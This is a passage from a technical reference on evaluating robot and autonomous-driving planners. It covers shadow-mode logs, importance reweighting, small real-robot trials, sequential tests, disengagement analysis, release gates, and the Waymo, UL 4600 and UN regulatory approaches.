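That conclusion holds only if the real driver would also have slowed down. In another test, a different planner was turning left when the researchers made the oncoming car speed up from 9 to 12 km/h to claim the right of way, and the planner failed to yield. The platform's traffic is realistic in general, since movements in its mixed tests correlated at 0.985 to 0.993 with those in real tests of five common situations. But a high correlation over whole runs does not establish what a particular driver would have done at one junction. Evaluators could run the simulation many times, with drivers who yield and drivers who do not, and report how the outcome varies.

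The estimate is more reliable when nothing in the scene reacts and the simulation is short. Suppose a driver brakes too late and hits a parked van on an otherwise empty street. In the log, the shadow planner commanded full braking 15 metres before the van, when the car was doing 50 km/h. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs v²/2a, or about 12 metres, to stop. If the brakes had responded at once, it would have stopped about 3 metres short of the van.

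### Tesla's claims about its customers' cars

Tesla has made the broadest public claims about shadow mode. Ubergizmo's *tesla autopilot mode runs in shadow mode* (2016) reports the company's position that, after a crash, shadow-mode data could show whether Autopilot would have avoided it, or might have caused one. This is plausible for a crash like the one with the parked van. In moving traffic, the log records only the first action the planner would have taken differently, so the answer depends on simulating what everyone would have done next.

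In a statement about its 2017 testing, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla said it analysed data from billions of miles of customers' driving. It said this data let it safely compare self-driving features with how drivers actually drive. Such a comparison can reveal disagreements on a scale no test fleet could match, but it does not measure how many crashes the features would prevent. Tesla also said it had tested no cars in autonomous mode on California's public roads that year, so it had no disengagements to report under the state's testing programme.

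According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), a paper by engineers outside the company, Tesla runs a new network in customers' cars in shadow mode and uses the data it collects to update the training set and the tests. It then retrains the network, tests it and returns it to shadow mode. This is a reasonable way to find gaps in the training data, though the logs may not be enough to establish that the network drives safely.

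### Reweighting logged outcomes

Reweighting logged runs, which came up under replay, needs no simulator. It is importance sampling again, with weights that correct for how often each controller chooses an action instead of how often a scenario occurs. For n logged runs, the estimated average outcome under the new planner is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ w_i R_i, with w_i = Π π_new(a_it | s_it) / π_old(a_it | s_it).

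R_i is the outcome of run i, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The action a_it is the one the robot carried out in situation s_it at step t of the run, and π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the new and old controllers would choose it. The weight is the product of the ratios π_new/π_old over all the steps in a run, so the log must include both probabilities for each executed action. The program in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* requires recording only the new planner's top-ranked action, which is not enough to calculate the weight.

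Suppose a delivery robot meets people in a doorway and decides once whether to wait or pass. The old controller waits 80% of the time, and the new planner would wait 40%. The log contains 1,000 runs.

| Action | Runs | Delivered on time | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 800 | 720 | 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 |
| Pass | 200 | 140 | 0.6/0.2 = 3 |

The estimate for the new planner is (0.5 × 720 + 3 × 140)/1,000, or 78%, compared with 86% for the old controller. Uneven weights make the estimate less certain. A common rule of thumb for the equivalent number of unweighted runs is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 500 here, half the number in the log.

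Suppose that the old controller always waits. All 1,000 runs are then waits with a weight of 0.4, and 900 of them end on time. The formula gives 0.4 × 900/1,000, or 36%, which in effect assumes that every attempt to pass would fail. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n, a common correction, gives 90%, which in effect assumes that passing works as well as waiting. The true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 96%, because the log contains no attempts to pass.

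The safety estimate is worse. If waiting never led to contact with a person, both versions of the formula give an estimated contact rate of zero, even if the new planner would hit someone every time it passed. Collecting more runs does not correct this. Evaluators can at least detect the problem by reporting how often the new planner proposes actions that the old controller never takes, which here is 60% of the time.

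Actions that the old controller rarely took cause nearly as much trouble. If it passed in only one run out of 1,000, that run would have a weight of 0.6/0.001, or 600, and its outcome alone would move the estimate by 60 points. Weights also become extreme when runs are long, as in the 100-step example in the replay section.

When a human is driving, the probabilities π_old are unknown, so evaluators have to estimate them from how drivers behaved in similar situations. This fails if drivers rely on something the sensors do not record. Suppose they pass a pedestrian only when the pedestrian waves them on. Passing will look safe in the log, but a planner that cannot see the wave will also pass people who are about to step out. If the controller in charge never takes an action, evaluators have to simulate it or let the robot try it under supervision to learn how it turns out.

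## Bounded real trials

Bounded real trials measure task benefit on the physical robot, but each run takes staff time and may break something. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers can usually carry out only 10 to 60 runs per policy. With so few runs, a change in the lighting or a generous assessor can affect the result as much as the planner does.

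### Limits and stopping rules

Evaluators of the office delivery robot from the opening section might confine it to one corridor, cap its speed at 0.5 metres per second and its contact force at 50 newtons, allow three minutes per delivery, and station a supervisor beside it with a stop button. Something other than the planner, such as the motor controller, has to enforce the speed and force caps, because a faulty planner may command values above them.

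The limits also restrict what the trial can establish. A trial without incidents at 0.5 metres per second is weak evidence of safety at 1.5 metres per second, where the robot would have nine times the kinetic energy and people would have a third of the time to step aside.

Evaluators can screen a planner before the main trial. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of laboratories that test each other's robot-arm policies. Before a new policy goes to the other laboratories, it must accept and return data in the right format, then pass a test in a few scenes run by a specially trained evaluator who is ready to intervene.

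A trial needs two kinds of stopping rule, both written down before the first run. One protects people and equipment, for example by ending the trial after any injury or a second contact above the force limit. The other sets when the comparison ends, because evaluators who stop when the new planner happens to be ahead can find benefits that do not exist.

### Matched starts and blind assessors

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) reports about 1,800 real trials run with these precautions. The team tested whether training one policy on many tasks helps it learn a new one. It trained a "large behaviour model" on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned it on each test task, and compared it with a policy trained on that task alone. Each policy made 50 attempts per task and condition.

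The team grouped the runs into bundles, each with a new starting arrangement. Every policy in a bundle attempted the task once from that arrangement, in random order. The operator reset the scene by moving the objects until the live camera image matched a picture laid over it. Random order spreads slow changes, such as fading daylight, across the policies. In Cowling's real runs, dim light alone kept many attempts from starting.

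The operators did not know which policy was running. For each task, they filled in a form of yes-or-no questions about milestones, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. The task-completion score was the share of milestones reached, which separates a robot that almost finishes from one that never moves. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them.

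The fine-tuned model had a significantly higher success rate on two of five long tasks that the shared training had not included, and a significantly higher completion score on four. The intervals describe only one trained version of each policy, so they do not show how much the result would change if the team retrained the policies. Cowling's four SmolVLA checkpoints suggest that it could change a lot.

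The time limit belongs in the plan because it can change the measured success rate. In one comparison, policies turned a mug upright more often on the real robot than in simulation, even though one would expect the task to be easier in simulation. Operators decided when to end a real run, whereas the simulator stopped at a fixed time. When the Toyota team applied the simulator's limit to the real recordings, the real success rate fell to a level similar to the simulated one.

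*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024) recommends reporting the test conditions, several measures besides success rate, a statistical analysis and a description of how the robot failed.

### Comparisons across laboratories

Trials in one laboratory test few rooms and objects, so Atreya and colleagues accept less control in exchange for variety. An evaluator at any of seven institutions arranges a scene, chooses a task, and runs two policies back to back from closely matched starts, without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 and states which one did better.

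A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)),

where θ is a policy's estimated ability. A difference of 1 means that evaluators would prefer the better policy about 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to allow for tasks of different difficulty.

The study compared seven policies in 612 pairwise comparisons. After each comparison, the evaluator also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 runs, which gave a full reference ranking. The ranking from the pairwise comparisons agreed with this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. Some of that advantage is probably because the pairwise comparisons and the reference ranking used the same scenes, while the conventional test used different ones.

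The method is useful for finding out which policy works better in general, but less so for finding out why, because evaluators seldom change one thing at a time. Preference can also differ from task benefit. Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but preferred one because it moved more swiftly or confidently, which could be a disadvantage near people. *RoboColosseum* (2026) also uses pairwise comparisons and allows more runs for pairs whose order is still uncertain.

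### Counting help

Evaluators need rules for runs in which the robot did not act alone. The following rules prevent help from counting as success.

| Event | Task result | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes control | Not a success, even if the task is later finished | Time, reason and estimated outcome without the takeover |
| A person moves an object or restarts the robot during a run | Not a success | Progress before the help |
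| The robot refuses the task or never starts | Not a success, and the run stays in the total | No engagement |
| The gate alters an action and the robot finishes unaided | A success for planner and gate together | Number and length of interventions |
| The gate stops the robot and a person has to free it | Not a success | Both the gate's stop and the help |
| Equipment fails for an unrelated reason | Repeat the run only under a rule fixed beforehand | Every repeated run and its cause |

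Suppose that in 100 runs a robot finishes 70 unaided, 12 after a takeover and 5 after a reset, refuses 8 and fails 5. Its success rate is 70%. Counting every finished task would give 87%, and dropping all the runs with help or a refusal would give 70 out of 75, or 93%.

If the gate altered an action in 18 of the 70 successful trials, those 18 still count as successes, since the gate is part of the robot. But the evaluators cannot credit them to the planner alone, because without the gate some might have succeeded anyway and others might have ended in a collision.

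If possible, supervisors should not know which planner is running. A supervisor who distrusts the new planner will take over earlier, which lowers the planner's success rate and hides some of its mistakes.

### Intervals and paired runs

Snyder and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the uncertainty in a single success rate. With at least 36 runs and a measured rate between 25% and 75%, the 95% interval is roughly the measured rate plus or minus 1/√N, where N is the number of runs. That is about 14 percentage points either way for 50 runs, 10 for 100 and 5 for 400.

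The difference between two planners' success rates is less certain than either rate. If both succeed about half the time in 50 separate runs each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 20 points either way. Running both planners from the same 50 starts can narrow it.

| | New planner succeeds | New planner fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old planner succeeds | 25 | 3 |
| Old planner fails | 12 | 10 |

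The old planner succeeds 28 times (56%) and the new one 37 times (74%), a benefit of 18 points. Treated as unrelated runs, these rates give an interval from about −0.4 to 36 points, which includes zero. A paired analysis uses the starts on which the outcomes differed. With b starts won only by the new planner and c won only by the old one, the benefit and its standard error are

benefit = (b − c)/n, standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

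Here b = 12, c = 3 and n = 50, so the standard error is 7.3 points and the approximate interval runs from 4 to 32 points. As a check, if neither planner were better, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, would occur about 3.5% of the time. Pairing would not improve precision if the two planners' outcomes from the same start were unrelated.

In one comparison by Snyder and colleagues, a robot folded a towel ten times from each of five starting arrangements. As with the 107 pairs from three tasks in the opening section, a claim about new arrangements needs a wider interval than a claim about those five.

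### Stopping a comparison early

An ordinary significance test assumes that evaluators fix the number of runs in advance and test once. If they test after every few runs and stop at the first significant result, each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Five evenly spaced tests at the 5% level raise the overall false-alarm rate to about 14%.

Sequential tests let evaluators check results repeatedly during a trial, but require stronger evidence at each check than a single test would. Snyder and colleagues developed one called STEP for runs that either succeed or fail. The evaluators choose a maximum number of runs, and STEP spreads the 5% risk of a false alarm evenly over them. Before the trial begins, it calculates which pairs of success counts justify stopping at each point. The table gives its results on real robots.

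| Comparison | Success rates over all runs | Maximum runs each | Runs each before a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel: early or later version of a policy | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill: unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate: more or fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Putting a carrot on a plate: Octo or OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

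A maximum of 100 runs was too low to reliably detect gaps of 8 or 9 points. If the true rates matched the measured ones, the maximum would have to be about 500 runs per side for a reliable decision. Most published robot trials are far too small to establish a benefit of that size. When the gap is large, a high maximum adds few runs. Raising it from 50 to 500 delayed the towel decision only from 19 runs to 23.

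In the towel comparison, the later version's squared error on held-out demonstrations was only 16% lower than the earlier version's, but its success rate was 36 percentage points higher. The drop in error accompanied a real benefit but gave little indication of its size.

*Beyond Binary Success* offers a test called N-SCORE that also accepts partial credit. It keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1 and changes after each pair of runs:

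E_n = E_(n−1) × [1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)],

where each r is a score from 0 to 1, and ξ, also from 0 to 1, sets how strongly one pair can move the total. The test chooses ξ before seeing the pair. If the new planner is no better, the total does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluators can therefore stop and declare a benefit when it does. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a success against a failure multiplies the total by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row are enough (1.5⁸ ≈ 26). One pair the other way halves the total, and the new planner would then need ten.

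Toyota used 500 runs to test policies on five real tasks. When the two methods were applied to those runs afterwards, STEP would have stopped testing after 376 runs and N-SCORE with partial credit after 286. The N-SCORE result is for a slightly different comparison, because partial credit can favor a policy that gets further through a task without finishing it more often. On the apple-cutting task, partial credit separated the policies after 29 runs each, while 50 runs each were not enough using success alone.

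Both tests require independent runs. Stopping at the first convincing result tends to exaggerate the benefit, so evaluators should report an interval that accounts for the early stop. If a comparison is settled after 19 runs, evaluators also have only those runs as evidence about harm.

### What zero harmful events shows

Suppose a robot has a probability p of a harmful event in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

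(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs without a harmful event | 95% upper limit on the event rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 20 collision-free runs with Huang and colleagues' filter are compatible with a true collision rate as high as one in seven. To show that harmful events occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, evaluators need about 3,000 runs without one, which take 250 hours at five minutes each. If one harmful event occurs, they need about 4,750 runs.

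A robot also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true event rate is 1 in 2,000 runs, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without an event.

The runs must be independent and resemble the intended use. Three thousand trips down one corridor, past the same two colleagues, test far fewer than 3,000 different situations. If engineers change the planner partway through the trial, the earlier runs no longer count in full, because they tested a different system.

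A trial can be large enough to show a task benefit but far too small to show safety. Suppose the old planner succeeds in 60 of 100 runs and the new one in 80 of 100, with no injuries in either group. The interval for the benefit is about 8 to 32 points, so the new planner is very probably better at the task. But the upper limit on the new planner's injury rate is 3%. If the old planner injures someone once in 1,000 runs, the trial cannot rule out that the new one is almost 30 times as dangerous.

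A trial of 100 runs with each planner contains plenty of task successes and failures to compare, but probably no injuries, because they are so rare. Even if the new planner doubled the injury rate from 1 to 2 in 1,000 runs, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no injuries with either planner. Evaluators would need about 23,500 runs with each planner to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

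### Tracing failures to a component

For *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (2026), Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues drove a Volkswagen van running the open-source driving system Autoware for 236 km in mixed traffic near Munich. They made 26 rides over four days in September 2025, following a fixed route of up to 9.9 km with city streets, country roads and a stretch of highway. A safety driver could take control at any time, and a remote operator could help when the van got stuck.

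People took control 30 times, or once every 7.9 km. An expert went through the recordings afterwards and assigned each disengagement to a cause.

| Cause | Disengagements | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | 40% | Lost track of objects (8), misread traffic lights (4) |
| Planning | 8 | 26.7% | Stuck behind stationary vehicles (6), failed to allow for hidden traffic (2) |
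| Safety driver | 6 | 20% | Took over although the van was driving safely and legally |
| Hardware | 3 | 10% | Lost the connection between computer and vehicle |
| Localisation | 1 | 3.3% | Position estimate drifted by about 2 metres |

The analysis attributes only eight of the 30 disengagements to the planner, so judging the planner by the total would be misleading. A perfect planner would still have left the other 22, unless it could also compensate for other components' faults. A release report that gave only the planner's share would be equally misleading, because two of the hardware failures occurred while the van was steering and nearly took it off the road.

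The behaviour alone often points to the wrong component. In one case, perception lost a bus directly ahead, and the van accelerated towards it because the road appeared clear to the planner. The behaviour looked like reckless planning. Evaluators can check the cause by replaying the scene with the bus restored. If the planner then brakes, perception was at fault, although a planner that kept the bus in memory for a few seconds might also have braked. This check is harder with a single network that maps images to actions, because there may be no separate object list to correct.

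The test also shows how small error rates add up. The van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights (98.7%) without a disengagement, but the disengagements at the other four made up 13% of the total.

The shares are rough estimates. The approximate 95% interval for planning's 26.7% is 14% to 44%, and all six planning deadlocks happened on the last part of the same route. One expert decided the categories, and Seegert and colleagues note that this judgement was subjective. They also sorted the events by severity, from critical failures to unnecessary interventions, because a raw count gives equal weight to a near-collision and a harmless deadlock.

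Unnecessary takeovers also matter for training. *DRARL* (2025), a method that retrains a driving policy on its disengagements, first tries to identify disengagements that had no evident reason or were unrelated to the policy, so that the policy doesn't learn to correct mistakes it didn't make.

### Estimating what a takeover prevented

Someone has to judge what the car would have done next to call a takeover unnecessary, because the recording shows only what happened after the supervisor intervened. If the car made contact in 2 of 100 runs and the supervisor took over in 12 others without contact, the car might have made contact in anywhere from 2 to 14 runs without the supervisor.

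Records from ordinary driving have the same gap. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cautions that its observations do not establish how a conflict would have developed if the assistance system had stayed on. The time the system switched off does not always identify the cause either, because the switch-off may follow a driver's input, a cancellation or the system's own exit.

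*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) is an early large-scale attempt to fill this gap. It covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, almost all with a trained operator at the wheel. For each disengagement, Waymo started a simulation from the car's actual position and speed and ran the same software version on the recorded sensor data. It then checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded path of another road user.

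An overlap between the simulated car and a recorded road user did not by itself count as a collision, because the recorded road user could not react to the car. When an overlap occurred, Schwall and colleagues replaced the road user's recorded path with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, including their reaction time.

More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. The paper classes 18 of the 47 contacts as actual and 29 as simulated. Two of the 29 were real contacts that followed a takeover and, according to the simulation, would have been worse without it. Counting only real contacts would have given 20 and missed more than half the total, including five of the eight severe enough to set off an airbag.

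The simulated outcomes depend on assumptions about how people behave. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because the researchers assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. An alert driver might have swerved. The behaviour model gave only one response to each situation, and Waymo, which built the model, also analysed the results. Schwall and colleagues themselves call such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

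The 65,000 miles driven without anyone at the wheel avoid this problem, but they are too few to establish a low collision rate. They included one contact, which gives a 95% upper limit of about one per 13,700 miles. That limit is approximate because Waymo extended the period to include the contact instead of fixing its end in advance. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) holds that neither simulation nor driving alone is enough for a confident decision, and describes using closed-course tests to check the simulator's assumptions about the car.

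*XMind* (2026) describes newer work by Nishiyama and colleagues that uses the same kind of simulation to diagnose failures, separating those a planner could have avoided from those it could not. A count of contacts does not distinguish a planner that had no way out from one that ignored a gap.

Learned world models can now generate the camera images that the car would have recorded under a different action, but they may leave out events that really happened. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Let H be the recording up to the takeover, F⁺ the recording after it, and a′ the action to be tested. The usual method generates a future Y from p(Y | H, a′), which describes what might generally follow. Evaluators need p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺) to find out what would have followed on this occasion, because it also uses the later recording.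 For example, only F⁺ would show a car that emerged from a side street just after the takeover.

Two world models were tested on 186 simulated cases, where rerunning the same scene with the other action showed the correct outcome. On a scale from 0 (the event is missing) to 1 (it appears as it should), the usual method scored 0.38 with one model and 0.31 with the other. Transferring the later recording to the new viewpoint and letting the model fill in only what remained unseen raised the scores to 0.70 and 0.67.

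The test covered one second after the action changed, and the other vehicles followed fixed scripts. Evaluating a longer period still requires a model of how people react.

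## Combining the evidence in a release decision

A team deciding whether to release a planner usually has results from several test settings, and they may not agree. The table shows what each setting can establish about the real robot in its intended use.

| Setting | Prediction quality | Closed-loop task benefit | Gate passage (run-time gate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Measured directly, in recorded situations | Not available, unless the log allows an estimate by reweighting | Measured directly, in recorded situations |
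| Closed-loop simulation | Estimated, assuming a realistic simulator | Estimated, on the same assumption | Estimated, on the same assumption |
| Shadow mode | Measured directly, in situations that the active controller creates | Estimated, assuming how others would have reacted | Measured directly, in situations that the active controller creates |
| Bounded real trial | Measured directly, within the trial's limits | Measured directly, if the baseline runs from matched starts | Measured directly, within the trial's limits |

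Direct measurements of a world model's predictions cover only actions the robot carried out. The rate of harm has no column because it can be measured only in real operation.

### When the settings disagree

Simulated and real results can seem to conflict when they are consistent. Suppose a planner hits someone once in 500 simulated runs and never in 200 real ones. If the simulated rate were exactly right, the robot would still have a 67% chance of completing 200 runs without contact, so the real trial does not contradict the simulation. More ordinary runs would be a slow way to find out whether the real robot has the same problem. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that driving on public roads does not effectively cover rare incidents, and describes short tests of critical scenarios in simulation or on a closed course. The team could stage the simulated collision on a closed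 course, with a dummy in place of the person.

If forecast error falls in replay but simulated success does not rise, the team can substitute a perfect predictor, as in the earlier experiments, to test whether the remaining forecast errors affect success. If they do, the team should measure those errors in the states the new planner reaches, because the improvement in replay may have come in other states.

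A new planner may outperform the old one in simulation but not on the real robot for at least three reasons. The real trials may have started from situations where the two planners perform alike, the simulator may be wrong, or the new planner may compute too slowly. The team can copy the starting situations from the real trials into the simulator and run both planners again. If the new planner's advantage disappears, the choice of starting situations probably explains the conflict. If it remains, the team can add the computing delay measured on the robot to the simulation. An advantage that remains even with the delay suggests a fault in the simulator.

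A gate may also accept nearly every proposal in shadow mode and then intervene often in a real trial. Either the planner's own actions, once it is in control, lead to states where the gate rejects more of its proposals, or the gate's corrections push the robot into states unfamiliar to the planner. To distinguish these causes, evaluators can run the simulation twice from the same starting states, once with the gate enforcing its decisions and once with it only logging them. If rejections become more frequent during a run even when the gate only logs them, the planner's own actions are a cause.

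### An invented case

Suppose a company runs delivery robots in hospitals and has trained a new planner with a better predictor. The company allows a planner to run unsupervised only if the run-time gate rejects at most 3% of the planner's proposals in shadow mode. This rule does not apply to supervised trials, so the company has also run one with the gate switched on.

| Test | Old planner | New planner |
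|---|---|---|
| Replay: average forecast error | 0.80 m | 0.60 m |
| Simulation: successes from the same 1,000 starts | 820 | 830 |
| Shadow mode: proposals that the gate rejects | 2% | 5% |
| Supervised real trial: contacts in 200 runs | Not tested | 0 |

Prediction improved. The error fell by a quarter on the same recordings, which is a result about those recordings and not yet about deliveries.

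The task benefit is unproven. The new planner succeeded from 60 starts where the old one failed, and failed from 50 where the old one succeeded. The gain is 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% interval of about −1.1 to 3.1, which includes zero. If the true gain is 1 point, the company would need about 8,600 paired starts for an 80% chance of detecting it. Running that many simulations may be feasible, but errors in the simulator could easily be larger than 1 point. The real trial did not include the old planner, so it provides no comparison between the two.

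The new planner fails the release gate because its 5% result exceeds the 3% limit, regardless of its better forecasts and possible gain in success. This failure does not establish that the new planner is more dangerous. The planner may be less safe because it relies on its sharper forecasts to pass closer to people, or the gate may use a safety margin that suited the old predictor's larger errors and is now too wide.

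To find out how many of the rejected proposals would have been harmful, the company can draw a random sample of them, recreate each situation in simulation and carry out the proposal with the gate off. It can then use the simulator's true positions to check which proposals break a safety requirement. The result depends on how the simulated people move, so the company should try several kinds of behaviour for them. If most of the rejected proposals are harmful, the planner needs work. If hardly any are, the company may have grounds to narrow the gate's margin, but it would then have to test the changed gate.

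The 200 real runs do not rule out a contact rate of up to about 1.5%. They tested the planner and the gate together, so if the company narrows the margin, the results will no longer apply to the system it wants to release. For now, it should keep the old planner in service.

### Setting and keeping a release gate

Before testing, a team has to write down the measure, the setting, the number of runs and how it will account for chance. Suppose the limit is a 3% rejection rate over 1,000 independent proposals. If the measured rate only has to be 3% or lower, a planner with a true rate of 3.5% passes about 22% of the time. The team could instead require the 95% upper limit on the rate to be below 3%, which allows about 20 rejections. The 3.5% planner would almost never pass, but a planner with a true rate of 2% would pass only a little more than half the time. Testing more proposals reduces both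 kinds of mistake, provided they come from separate situations, since proposals made a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), which structures the safety argument for automated vehicles, proposes separate "global" and "scenario-based" criteria for acceptable risk. The two cars with different cut-in performance in the simulation section show why both are useful. If the limits are 0.5% for the overall collision rate and 15% for the collision rate in cut-ins, planner A meets only the overall limit and planner B meets only the cut-in limit.

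A good task score should not make up for a failed safety limit. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* applies fixed requirements first, and a system that fails one gets no further evaluation. The team still has to balance safety against usefulness, because no robot could operate under a limit of zero risk. It should do this when it sets the limit, before anyone knows which version will fail. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) allows for exceptions, such as deploying a system that only partly meets one criterion when the need is urgent and the shortfall is known and mitigated, but it treats some low scores as grounds to stop until someone corrects them. A team that wants such exceptions should decide in advance which limits allow them.

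Repeatedly tuning a planner against the same test set makes the test results less reliable. Suppose engineers try 20 versions that are no better than the old planner, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck. If the results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one version does. The engineers will naturally put that version forward. Testing it once on scenarios that nobody used for tuning brings the chance of a false success back to 2.5%. If the engineers then change the planner in response to the results, they have used those scenarios for tuning too.

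Changes to the system also invalidate some earlier evidence. A new gate margin leaves the predictor's replay error unchanged, but it alters which actions the robot carries out and therefore which situations it meets, so the team has to repeat the closed-loop simulations and the real runs. Retraining the predictor affects every test. Consumer Reports (2026) likewise told NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, that automated-car companies need processes that keep safety claims valid as the software changes.

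Repeating official approval for every update would be slow. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed to a United Nations working group in October 2026 that regulators oversee a company's processes for developing and changing AI, which would avoid re-approval of model updates. That would make the developer's own retesting more important.

### Waymo's approval procedure

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo approves a new version of its driving system. The company reviews twelve criteria, which include both the car's performance and the quality of processes such as cybersecurity and risk management. Each approval covers one configuration of software and hardware on a particular vehicle for a particular use.

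Three of the criteria come close to the quantities in this reference:

- Collision avoidance testing puts the system into conflicts that other road users cause and compares it with a benchmark. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. Better and worse results can offset each other within a group of scenarios, but each group has its own minimum score.
- Predicted collision risk compares the expected number of collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark. The estimate combines real events with simulations of what would otherwise have happened.
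- Impeded progress covers improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to recover, so a car that avoids collisions by standing still can fail here.

None of the twelve criteria is forecast accuracy, although the technical requirements for individual components might include it.

Before release, Waymo gathers evidence from simulation, closed courses and public roads. Afterwards, it checks its predictions against what the cars did. Its guidelines set no minimum amount of testing for each source and leave out the numerical targets. The expert responsible for each method recommends a target, a committee of senior leaders reviews it, and a safety board approves it before the evaluation begins. The same board decides on the release. A new criterion usually starts as background information and may become part of the formal review later.

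Waymo considers its criteria together rather than treating each as a separate gate. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom establishes an unreasonable risk, and that no criterion formally takes priority, though single events have blocked whole deployments. The board can also approve a version with a mileage cap, only for some cities, or in stages across the fleet.

This leaves room for judgement about problems that no threshold anticipated, and a mileage cap reduces the number of people exposed to an unexpected fault. But without the targets, an outsider cannot tell whether a strong result on one criterion made up for a weak one on another. The account also comes entirely from Waymo's staff, who offer it as a proposal that may change. Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to establish that a system is ready.

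### UL 4600

UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products that operate without human supervision. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is the latest in the American National Standards Institute's online catalogue. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), this edition added autonomous trucks, and the standard is based on a safety case for a particular use in a particular environment.

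When it published the first edition of the standard, Underwriters Laboratories (2020) listed testing, validation of the autonomous functions and "tool qualification" among the subjects a safety case has to cover. A simulator is one such tool, so a company that relies on simulated results needs evidence that the simulator is fit for purpose. Under the standard, the company chooses its own mix of simulation, track and road testing and has to justify it. A 3% limit on gate rejections would also be the company's own claim, and it would have to explain why 3% is low enough.

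### The United Nations rules

The United Nations rules on automated driving consist of two texts, for countries with different legal systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 was made under a separate agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, until the end of January 2027, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. After the vote in June 2026, UN News had reported that the rules should enter into force in about a month, which was too early for this regulation. The technical regulation takes effect only through national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for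 Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027.

Manufacturers have to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that each test environment is credible. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a provision of Regulation No. 185 under which assessors check that "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" supports the safety case. Foretellix, which sells testing software, takes this to mean that a company must either justify a gap in one kind of testing or close it with another. For example, a company can simulate a child running in front of its car and repeat the event on a track with a dummy, since it can't wait for this to happen on a public road.

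Assessors may also run their own tests to confirm the company's claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a proposed explanation of the regulation, these tests can be virtual and can include conditions at or beyond the edge of the system's intended operating range.

The rules set few numerical requirements for a planner. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* explain that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft technical regulation, found no quantitative performance requirements. The general standard requires the system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.

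Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry, both object that this standard lacks an objective measure. Consumer Reports asks for independent assessment so that manufacturers' safety cases do not go unreviewed. The Alliance defends self-certification and doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to judge these systems. It also complains that the draft never defines how much validation is "sufficient", which could leave companies testing without end.

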